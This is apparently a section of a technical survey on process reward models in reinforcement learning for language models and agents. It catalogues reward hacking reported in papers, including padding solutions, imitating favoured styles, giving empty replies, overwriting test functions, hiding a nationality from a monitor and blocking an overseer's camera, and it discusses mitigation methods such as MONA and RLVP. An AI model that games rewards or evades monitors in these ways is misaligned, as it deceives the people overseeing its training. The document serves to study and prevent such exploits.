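A benchmark uses a fixed set of steps, so it can't show how an evaluator's accuracy changes as training makes the steps it overrates more common. Suppose an evaluator is right about 90% of ordinary steps but always overrates one bad habit, such as announcing that a check has succeeded without running it. If this habit makes up 0.1% of steps, a benchmark the size of AgentProcessBench would contain about nine examples, and the evaluator would still score about 90%. If each update then raises the odds of the habit by 5% and the outcome reward doesn't counteract this, the habit would make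 up 12% of the agent's steps after 100 updates and 95% after 200. By then the evaluator would be right about only 5% of the agent's steps, while its benchmark score would still be about 90%. Detecting the change would require labelling new steps from the agent during training.

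## Training runs in which the agent exploited its step evaluator

When a policy exploits its step evaluator, the evaluator's scores keep rising while success, measured separately, stalls or falls. Researchers have recorded this pattern many times, mostly in training on mathematics and occasionally in training on agent tasks. The policies padded their solutions with easy steps, copied a style that scored well, avoided writing anything that could be wrong, or repeated whatever earned reward. Some of these exploits relied on the evaluator's mistakes, but others would have worked even if every step score had been correct.

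### Padding with easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) described an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that credits each step with the rewards that follow it. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy on the MATH test from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a process reward model's score for every step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

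The model learned to write very long solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with short steps such as "Understand pattern." (which scored 0.98) and "Solve." (0.93), and its later steps were single words or symbols. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each added to the total, which reached 146. A correct answer was worth 5, so the outcome reward had little influence.

The evaluator's training labels help explain why it gave such high scores. They were hard Monte Carlo labels, which tend to rate a pointless step as good because it leaves the chance of success unchanged. "Understand pattern." isn't wrong, but PPO training rewards the agent each time it repeats the step, much as an agent could collect a flat bonus by revisiting a product page.

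Gao and colleagues tried several fixes. Normalising the step scores only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. In tests on artificially padded solutions, a fixed penalty per step could still leave the padded version with a higher total than the correct one. Two other changes worked better:

- *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at 0, so an extra step can never add reward.
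- *Delta* pays the difference between a step's score and the next step's score. Over a whole solution these differences cancel, leaving only the first step's score.

With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%, only 0.9 points above training on correct answers alone. The combination also helped in nearly all comparisons across six models, but for this model, most of the gain came from recovering lost accuracy.

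Cheng and colleagues trace a similar failure to summing step scores. In their example, a wrong solution has nine steps, of which the first three describe a plan and the other six carry it out. The PRM reasonably gives the wrong steps negative scores. The table shows the credit each step receives under summation and under their alternative, the minimum rule, leaving out the baseline that training subtracts.

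| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When step rewards are summed, training on this failed attempt makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to calculate. A policy trained this way ends up planning without solving anything. Given a sum of three trigonometric terms, one such policy wrote seven steps of advice, such as combining the constant terms, and never calculated a number.

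Under the minimum rule, the worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. The plan now gets the same low score as the failed step. The rule also removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation of this rule in training.

When training used the sum of step rewards, average accuracy fell to about 30% by training step 80, below the untrained model's 39.5%. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also had outcome rewards. Training with the minimum step reward stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

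The minimum rule is less suitable for agents because it gives no credit to steps after the worst one, even if they repair the mistake.

Rewarding the fraction of good steps doesn't prevent padding either. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that was 40% the fraction of steps marked correct and 60% the evaluator's verdict on the whole solution. If one step in five is wrong, the fraction contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the reward. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones raises this to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 without changing the mathematics. The policy learned to split simple operations in this way, and this reward led to the lowest test accuracy of the four reward designs compared.

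### Imitating a favoured style

An evaluator can also reward text for sounding like good reasoning. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* by editing solutions and checking how the scores from two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

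The benchmark PRM-BiasBench uses GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench. Four change only the wording or the order within a step. The other four corrupt the reasoning or break its connection to the question, for example by inserting an unjustified assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. The table gives the average change in score.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
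|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both evaluators' scores correctly stayed steady when only the wording changed, but the evaluators were much less reliable at detecting damaged inputs. Skywork's scores barely changed in response to false assumptions, while Qwen's barely changed when the question was missing. The result for unrelated questions is unclear because the paper's averages conflict with its text, which describes a typical drop of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen.

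The averages may make the evaluators look worse than they are, because ProcessBench includes many flawed solutions, and a solution that already scores near 0 can't fall much further. Tiwari and colleagues also optimised text directly against the evaluators. This greatly inflated a small evaluator's scores for flawed solutions but inflated the larger evaluators' scores little or not at all.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

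To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME while preserving the mathematics. Training had raised the average score by 0.395, from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it by 0.169, to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style.

The other 57% is whatever remained after rephrasing. Some of it may be elaborate but wrong arguments rather than better mathematics, and accuracy stayed close to zero. The 43% attributed to style is approximate because the comparison lacks a rephrased version of the untrained policy's solutions. If rephrasing lowers any solution's score by 0.02, as it did on average for the larger Skywork model, the share due to style falls to 38%.

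Wording mattered much more here than in PRM-BiasBench, where an evaluator from the same family hardly reacted to rephrasing. This may be partly because the evaluator in that test was larger. The benchmark also used ordinary solutions, whereas training had pushed the policy towards wording that this particular evaluator overrated.

*PAPO* (2026) describes a policy that learned a complete high-scoring template. After 1,000 training steps on step scores alone, its accuracy on OlympiadBench was 2.4%. On an easier problem, it still gave correct but inflated solutions. On a problem it couldn't solve, all three of its samples drifted into the same short, tidy solution to a different, simple problem. A judge that checks only whether the steps are sound would give that solution full marks. PRM-BiasBench tests for this weakness by replacing the question with an unrelated one.

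### Avoiding anything that could be wrong

Tiwari and colleagues' run with Qwen's evaluator collapsed faster. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so there is nothing in it for an error-detecting evaluator to penalise.

The reward in this run was the minimum score over steps, so using the minimum did not prevent the collapse. It may have contributed to the collapse, because a minimum favours stopping early. If each step of a real solution has a 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one, and a response of a single harmless sentence avoids nearly all of that risk.

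Cheng and colleagues eventually had the same problem with their own method. In one run, the outcome reward, which they recorded but did not use for training, fell sharply at step 270 while the step reward rose. Policies that reached this state replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Some form of exploitation appeared in every experiment that used only the PRM. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their PRM scoring each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. An outcome checker would have given these replies 0. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable when they used the minimum.

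The runs by Tiwari and colleagues were an unusually harsh test because the policy was small, could solve almost none of the problems, and received no outcome reward. It therefore had little chance to raise its score without exploiting the evaluator, and its accuracy had little room to fall. On easier problems, Cheng and colleagues' policy improved by about ten points before the exploit came to dominate its behaviour. The runs show which exploits these evaluators allow, but not how often exploitation would occur in a more typical training run.

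Policies have also raised their reward by merging steps. Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each step's reward. With a baseline of 0.2 per step, a four-step solution that earns 0.8 in total keeps 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, while a one-step solution that earns the same total keeps 0.6. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separated its steps, so the evaluator treated the whole solution as one step. Rahman and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Under that rule, a sound step earns 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution.

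Changing the step evaluator can replace one exploit with another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a policy rewarded by an evaluator trained on human labels produced no real steps, while a policy rewarded by an evaluator trained without them wrote a single step and stopped. The researchers then trained a third evaluator on the second one's labels. The policy trained with this evaluator no longer gave trivial answers, but it put its entire solution into one long step.

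Agents can similarly put off any action that might score badly. In DM-PRM's WebShop pilot, the agent browsed more and bought less because its purchases had low scores.

### Repeating rewarded actions

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to critique two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. With only two options, the model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a quarter of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same points as a human critic's.

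The researchers' first version of the reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. A test of accuracy would not have ruled out recall. When computed by the strongest judge they tried, on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, recall was the most accurate of their measures, at 94%.

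The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. In longer runs, the model began repeating identical critiques and its responses became very long. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

A judge that counts every copy could produce this result. As an invented example, suppose the human made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching point nine more times, precision rises to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61, which is above the 0.5 that earns the reward. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the judge to check for repetition first. In their standard design, critiques earn reward only when the final choice is correct, which apparently did not prevent the exploit.

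Agents have also repeated actions for reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned 0.02 for each message it sent to other agents. It began sending duplicate messages and writing duplicate diary entries, although diary entries earned no reward. Both behaviours became more common late in training. The run was otherwise successful, so an exploit doesn't always ruin performance, but it can spread to similar, unrewarded behaviour.

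For software tasks, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a judge model to check, among other things, whether an agent repeatedly tries to fix a problem and test the result. The paper warns that an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. Agents can exploit rules written in code in similar ways. DM-PRM's rule for ALFWorld led the agent to look around and check its inventory instead of advancing the task.

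### Rising scores and falling success in ALFWorld

The best-documented decline in an agent comes from *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, in which Sanjiban Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on household tasks in ALFWorld. The method, AgentPRM, works in rounds:

1. The agent makes 10,000 attempts at the training tasks.
2. For each action taken in a given situation, the method averages the final rewards of all the attempts that passed through it, with later rewards discounted.
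3. A PRM learns to predict these averages.
4. The agent trains to prefer actions that the PRM scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its previous version.

The next round starts with new attempts by the updated agent, so the evaluator also learns from more recent behaviour. The agent's success rate in unseen rooms rose from 64.9% before the first round to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after the three rounds. When the evaluator also chose among 16 proposed actions at each turn, success reached 91.0%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 65.7% and 76.1% of tasks, but they were only prompted, while the smaller agent had trained on thousands of similar games.

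In a run with an evaluator trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after about 400 training steps, while the evaluator's scores on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several evaluators on different parts of the data, hoping that they would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose. This may be because the attempts all came from the same agent, so the evaluators' training data had similar gaps. Retraining the evaluator on the updated agent's attempts allowed further progress from one round to the next.

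Choudhury does not identify how the agent raised its scores. The agent may have found a specific trick or drifted into situations that were rare in the evaluator's training data and that the evaluator overrated. Success can also fall without exploitation. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% and then recovered, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the evaluator.

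The cause is also uncertain in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), which describes several models that solve mathematics problems together. The researchers scored each turn with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, and training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, which is plausible given what Tiwari and colleagues found with the same evaluator, but a collapse alone doesn't establish it.

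### Which exploits come from scoring steps?

Many of these failures can also occur without step rewards. Without format rules, Rahman and colleagues' policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The evaluator graded the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. This kind of trick can work on any model that reads a whole solution and gives a single verdict. Such a model can also misjudge a solution because it favours a certain style.

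Rewards based only on the answer also have weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues treated the most common of 16 answers as correct, and training collapsed after 150 steps because the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Cheng and colleagues had a run collapse in only five updates after an exact answer check accepted long, repetitive solutions that happened to end correctly. When they gave detected repetition a reward of 0, the policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

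*Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that research agents rewarded for the format of their tool calls and the correctness of their answers learned to call tools without using the results. Developers of large models have also reported agents exploiting outcome checkers.

Some exploits would work even if every step score were correct, because they come from the formula that combines the scores. Adding up the scores favours padding, since a needless step can still be sound. Using the fraction of good steps favours splitting good steps, dividing by the number of steps favours merging steps, and taking the minimum score favours stopping early. A more accurate evaluator would not remove these exploits. An outcome reward doesn't create the same incentives because it doesn't depend on the number of steps.

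This distinction is easy to miss in classifications based on what the policy exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploits of surface features, reasoning shortcuts, the evaluator and the environment, and puts both excessive length and favoured formatting under surface features. But if the excessive length comes from adding up rewards for sound steps, the remedy is to change the formula that combines them, while a bias towards certain formatting requires a better evaluator.

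Agents can also exploit step rewards that are given for good behaviour regardless of the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that rewarded certain behaviours separately from correct answers. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The author argues that changing the reward weights only moves the exploit elsewhere, because the policy can still collect the behaviour rewards without being right. Gao and colleagues' padded solutions are an extreme example, since their step scores far exceeded the reward for a correct answer.

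Agents may have fewer ways to exploit how steps are counted than models that write mathematical solutions. A model writing a solution can split or merge steps by adding or removing line breaks, but an agent's step normally ends when the environment responds. An agent limited to one tool call per turn can't combine a search and a purchase into a single step. It can still take extra turns or give up early, and either could increase its reward under a badly chosen formula.

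## Experiments on limiting the damage from evaluator error

Policies often exploit learned step evaluators, so researchers have looked for ways to train with flawed ones. Some methods improve the scores. Modecrua and colleagues calibrated their scores against success, and Cheng and colleagues credited each step with the lowest score from that point on. Other methods limit the harm that wrong scores can do. In most of these, the outcome checker's verdict takes precedence over the step scores, which helps only if that verdict is right.

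### Giving the outcome checker priority

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses its step evaluator, a process reward model (PRM), only when every attempt at a problem fails, because outcome rewards then give GRPO nothing to learn from. It credits each step with the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the attempt, then normalises these sums across the group of attempts. If some attempts succeed and others fail, VeriGate trains on the outcome rewards alone. If every attempt succeeds, it ignores the PRM.

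The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems. Some runs used a cruder step reward, multiplying the PRM's scores to get one reward for the whole solution.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome rewards | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome rewards | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, all problems | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
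| VeriGate's step credit, all problems | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate matters more than the credit formula. Without it, both ways of using the PRM did worse than plain GRPO, and with it both did better. VeriGate's lead over GRPO is three points, and most of that comes from the AMC competition problems, where it answered about ten more of the 83 questions correctly. It leads Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only method that corrects a bias in GRPO, by only 1.2 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead over GRPO is 1.6 points. (The abstract's improvements of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on AMC counts as 84%.)

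The evaluator still has a lot of influence. Before training, every attempt failed on 46% of the MATH problems, and after one pass through the data with GRPO the figure was still 40%. On these problems, the PRM alone determines what the model learns. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the sums in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. But the model still has an incentive to pad its attempts with extra steps. Suppose one failed attempt has two steps, another has four, and the PRM scores every step 0.5. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.0 and 0.5 for the short attempt and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the long one. After normalising, the long attempt's first step gets an advantage of +1.72 and the short attempt's gets −0.16.

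In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained only on problems that GRPO had failed to solve. The policy rewarded with the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the PRM it trained with, but 0.03 under a different PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had adapted less to the quirks of one evaluator. Each policy solved fewer than 2% of these problems. Gan and colleagues used a similar gate and found that an evaluator trained on human labels erased GRPO's entire gain, so a gate can't compensate for a poor evaluator.

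Step rewards can also guide exploration without being part of the agent's own training objective. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two phases. In the first, a copy of the agent trains on step rewards for three updates, then attempts 28 tasks eight times each. Outcome rewards replace the step scores for those attempts. In the second, the original agent trains on outcome rewards for three updates, with an eighth of each batch drawn from the copy's highest-scoring attempts. The cycle then repeats with a new copy.

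The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Algorithm and model size | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, RSPO | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| PPO, 1.5B | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| GRPO, 7B | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO, 7B | 92.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
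| PPO, 7B | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but it would be surprising for all 12 to favour RSPO by chance. Over three updates of the final agent, RSPO also makes 2.3 times as many attempts as GRPO. GRPO makes 384, while RSPO makes 336 with the agent, 336 to train the copy and 224 to collect its trajectories. The extra attempts don't seem to explain the gain, because when the copy trained on outcome rewards instead, success in WebShop was 64.1%, slightly below plain GRPO.

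An agent trained only on the evaluator's scores in WebShop learned to exploit the evaluator, as its success rate rose and then fell while the scores kept rising. RSPO's benefit also depends on keeping the step-reward phase short. In a separate WebShop comparison, RSPO reached 66.4% success with phases of three updates, but only 61.7%, the same as GRPO, with phases of five or ten. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the step scores lowered success to 60.9%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 128 episodes, in which case RSPO's best gain over GRPO would be about six more successful purchases.

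A bad evaluator can therefore waste RSPO's exploration but can't directly reward the final agent for a useless habit. Errors in the outcome checker are more dangerous because RSPO reuses the copy's highest-scoring attempts. If the copy found a loophole in the checker, the attempts that exploit it would get priority in the agent's training.

### Combining the rewards so that success counts most

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, use both rewards throughout training. Their method, PPR, trains agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter evaluator chooses relevant principles from a fixed list, such as correctness and relevance, and scores each step from 0 to 1. A rule called ReNorm then combines this score p with the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

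step reward = p + o − 1

A search that scores 0.8 earns 0.8 in a successful attempt and −0.2 in a failed one. No step before the final answer can earn a positive reward in a failed attempt or a negative one in a successful attempt. RLAnything's combined reward has the same property when λ is 1.

Xu and colleagues trained agents on two question sets, NQ and HotpotQA, and tested them on these and five others. The table compares PPR with Search-R1, which uses only outcome rewards.

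| Agent | Search-R1, training sets | PPR, training sets | Search-R1, other sets | PPR, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 33.8% | 41.6% | 32.3% | 35.8% |
| 7B | 40.6% | 42.7% | 36.4% | 39.0% |

PPR's lead on the other question sets is about half its lead on the training sets with the smaller agent, but slightly larger than its training-set lead with the bigger agent. ReSearch, another outcome-only method, averages 38.5% on the other sets with a 7-billion-parameter agent, only 0.6 points behind PPR. The agents still answer factual questions with the same search tool, so the sets that Xu and colleagues call out-of-domain are closer to a test on unseen tasks than a test in a new environment. Search-R1, the outcome-only baseline, may also have been weak, since its training reward became unstable or collapsed in Xu and colleagues' runs with the smaller model.

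How the rewards were combined made a large difference. On three of the question sets, the smaller agent averaged 49% with ReNorm, 38% with the raw step scores, and 44% to 45% with two other ways of combining the rewards. Search-R1 averaged 43%. The evaluator also mattered. When Xu and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen3-8B model as the evaluator, the smaller agent did no better than Search-R1 and the larger one did worse, partly because general models often failed to produce a valid score. However, accuracy, the usual measure, hardly distinguished the two evaluators. In a test of search trajectories, PPR's own evaluator was right on only 61% of steps, compared with 59% for Qwen3-8B.

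ReNorm prevents bad step scores from making a failed attempt look good, but it can still favour the wrong behaviour among successful attempts. If later rewards count in full, three searches that score 0.8 each add 2.4 to a successful attempt, while one search adds 0.8. An agent that is likely to succeed can therefore increase its reward by searching more than necessary. The agent in Xu and colleagues' analysis didn't do this and settled on one search per question.

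*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the step scores so that they cannot alter which policy is best. Its version of generalised reward matching (GRM) subtracts an attempt's average step score from each of its step scores. For example, scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to zero. The attempt's total reward then equals its outcome reward, however many steps it has. This resembles potential-based shaping, where bonuses also cancel over a trajectory.

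Their other method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes scores only where necessary. It raises a successful attempt's step total to a reference level if the total is below that level, and lowers a failed attempt's step total if the total would let the attempt match a successful one.

Forbes and colleagues checked GRM and ADOPS on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions, in which each step had a label of 1 or −1. For each question, they found the solutions with the highest total reward. With the original step scores added to the outcome reward, 30% of these solutions were wrong, compared with 21% with the Delta method of Gao and colleagues. Delta leaves the first step's score in the total, so a wrong solution with a good first step gets 0 + 1 = 1, while a correct one with a bad first step gets 1 − 1 = 0. With GRM and ADOPS, none of the highest-scoring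 solutions were wrong.

This result follows from how GRM and ADOPS work, and the check involved no training, so it doesn't show whether either method helps a model learn. GRM gives every failed attempt the same total, so when all attempts fail, a version of GRPO that compares whole attempts gets no signal. ADOPS can leave some differences between failed attempts, but its simplified form assumes that each step fully determines the next situation, which is true of written solutions but not of an agent waiting for a customer's reply.

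### Updating the evaluator as the policy changes

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) is designed to keep the evaluator accurate on the policy's current behaviour. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME maintains both a policy and an evaluator, and obtains step scores during training from outcome labels alone. The method then combines these scores with the outcome rewards to calculate advantages.

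*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes how to get step scores without step labels. The evaluator is a language model that scores text by a log-ratio, as in iStar, here between its own probability for the text and a reference model's. It is trained so that its score for a whole solution predicts whether the solution is correct. A solution's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the sum over a step's tokens can serve as that step's score.

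The evaluator can therefore learn from the policy's latest attempts as soon as the outcome checker has marked them. If the policy adopts a habit that the evaluator overrates, and the habit leads to failures, those failures should lower its score. A harmless but useless habit is harder to correct, because attempts that contain it still succeed.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies another weakness. Training fits the score of a complete answer, but the method then uses scores of incomplete ones. If a correct two-step answer should have a total of 4, step scores of −2 and 6 fit as well as 3 and 1, but they would discourage a sound first step. Frequent updates don't necessarily remove this error. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on iStar that PRIME also works only when the outcome is either success or failure. It therefore can't use the partial credit that WebShop gives.

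For agents, the closest evidence comes from iStar and RLAnything, which also update their evaluators during training. iStar improved on its outcome-only baseline, and RLAnything did better with an updated evaluator than with a fixed one. But in both methods the evaluator learns partly from the outcome checker and can pick up the checker's mistakes.

### Penalising only what a rule can verify

RLVP, which Li and Shi published in July 2026, replaces the learned evaluator with rules in code. They argue that in many environments it is easy to verify that an action was bad, but not that it was useful. For example, a program can check whether an agent phoned a bank outside business hours, but checking whether a question helped resolve a billing dispute is much harder. RLVP therefore penalises verified bad actions and uses only the outcome reward to credit success.

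RLVP applies the penalty only to the text of the offending action. If a rule requires a preparatory step, such as reading a file before overwriting it, the agent also earns a small credit for that step. RLVP normalises these penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward, so that neither outweighs the other. It also starts training with a few scripted examples of correct behaviour, because an agent can't earn credit for something it never tries. Once the agent reliably follows the rules, the penalties and credits fade out.

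Outcome rewards may not discourage breaking these rules at all. An agent that skips a required check may finish sooner and succeed more often. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke such rules in nearly every episode. With RLVP, nearly all episodes were free of violations, and task success remained high.

Li and Shi also tested penalties for destructive commands in TerminalBench, where the agent runs real shell commands in an isolated container. Over five runs, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 with outcome rewards alone. The agent trained with the penalty also took more productive actions, about 13 per episode compared with four under outcome-only training, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing less.

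Success was low in both conditions, at 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty made a mostly unsuccessful agent less destructive, but not whether it would lower a capable agent's success rate. The count also includes only violations that the rules cover. If the rules cover deleting a directory but not overwriting its contents, the agent could still destroy the data without a penalty.

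Li and Shi's evidence that penalties alone lead to inaction comes from a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote formal proofs in Lean. When its only reward was a penalty for commands that caused errors, its success rate collapsed to essentially zero in all three runs. When a credit for progress was added, one run avoided the collapse completely, but the other two still collapsed. No run collapsed when the signal had no penalty.

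The same problem occurred in the airline tasks of τ-bench when the rules had little to do with success. A general rule about confirming before making a call led the agent to avoid risky calls altogether. Rules based on the airline's policy prevented this but did no better than outcome-only training. Li and Shi's explanation is that such rules can exclude forbidden changes, but the remaining difficulty is working out which permitted change the customer wants.

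Li and Shi also had the model judge its own actions. In a customer-service experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the self-critic detected every violation that the rules detected, and 94% of the actions it flagged were real violations. Yet after training with the self-critic, the model committed 0.94 violations per episode and had no task success, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 after training with the rules. Li and Shi blame the false alarms and call the rules decisive in every run. But the success rate of 0.33 has a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what three runs would give if one succeeded completely and two failed, so the evidence for the rules is weaker than they suggest.

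In the airline tasks, a self-critic predicted failures in finished attempts much better than the rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. But when it was used as a training reward, the average reward fell to zero, while outcome-only training reached 0.50. An evaluator good enough to help a developer find failures may still be unsuitable for training.

Rules can also reward progress that a program can verify. In Lean, giving credit for each reduction in the number of unproved goals let a 4-billion-parameter model reach 90% success in an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for outcome rewards alone. Both methods ended at about the same success rate. In software repair, giving credit for each passed test was useless because none of 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model passed any of the tests that mattered.

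Partial credit doesn't necessarily prevent cheating either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda studied a coding environment where the model could overwrite the function that ran its tests. Compared with all-or-nothing credit, credit for each passed test did not significantly delay the cheating and made almost no difference to how much the model was cheating by the end.

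### Approving steps without using later rewards

If an agent can tamper with its own tests, giving the outcome checker more authority makes the problem worse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach and stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this approval immediately. The two objectives for an action are:

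ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person, a model or a rule. Its approval must not depend on what happened after the action, which excludes Monte Carlo scores. An agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

One of MONA's experiments shows how this prevents multi-step reward hacking. An agent writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that those tests help to grade. The tests earn a reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and the program then earns 1 under the easy tests but only 0.4 under the thorough ones (invented figures). Ordinary training gives the easy tests a total of 2.0 and the thorough ones 1.4, so the agent learns to write easy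 tests. Under MONA, the program's reward doesn't affect the first step, so both kinds of test earn 1, and an overseer's slight preference for thorough tests is enough to give them the higher reward.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment ten times with each method, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model. Ordinary training produced a high measured reward, above MONA's, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests, where MONA's programs did much better. A developer who looked only at the measured reward would have chosen the agent that wrote worse programs.

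In the second environment, an agent rewrites a loan application and then decides whether to approve it. The applicant's nationality helps predict how the loan will perform, but a monitor checks the rewritten text for mentions of it. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide the nationality in the text so that it could use the information for its decision. MONA does not reward the rewriting step for a better decision later, and the agent did not learn to hide the nationality. In the third environment, a simple grid world, an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera watching it. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, but MONA did not.

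Ordinary training also used step-level rewards in these experiments, so the difference came from whether later rewards could influence earlier steps. This somewhat supports Uesato and colleagues' argument that judging actions separately from their results removes an incentive to manipulate. But Farquhar and colleagues designed the environments to contain a multi-step hack, and the two that used language models were only two steps long. It is unclear how well an overseer could judge the 15th action of a long web task without knowing its result.

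MONA works with somewhat noisy approval, and it produces better policies when the overseer has better foresight. If approval depends on outcomes, however, multi-step hacks can return. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the overseer within a single step. For example, an assistant can get approval for each answer that tells users what they want to hear, and an agent can try to persuade the overseer that a useless action is promising.

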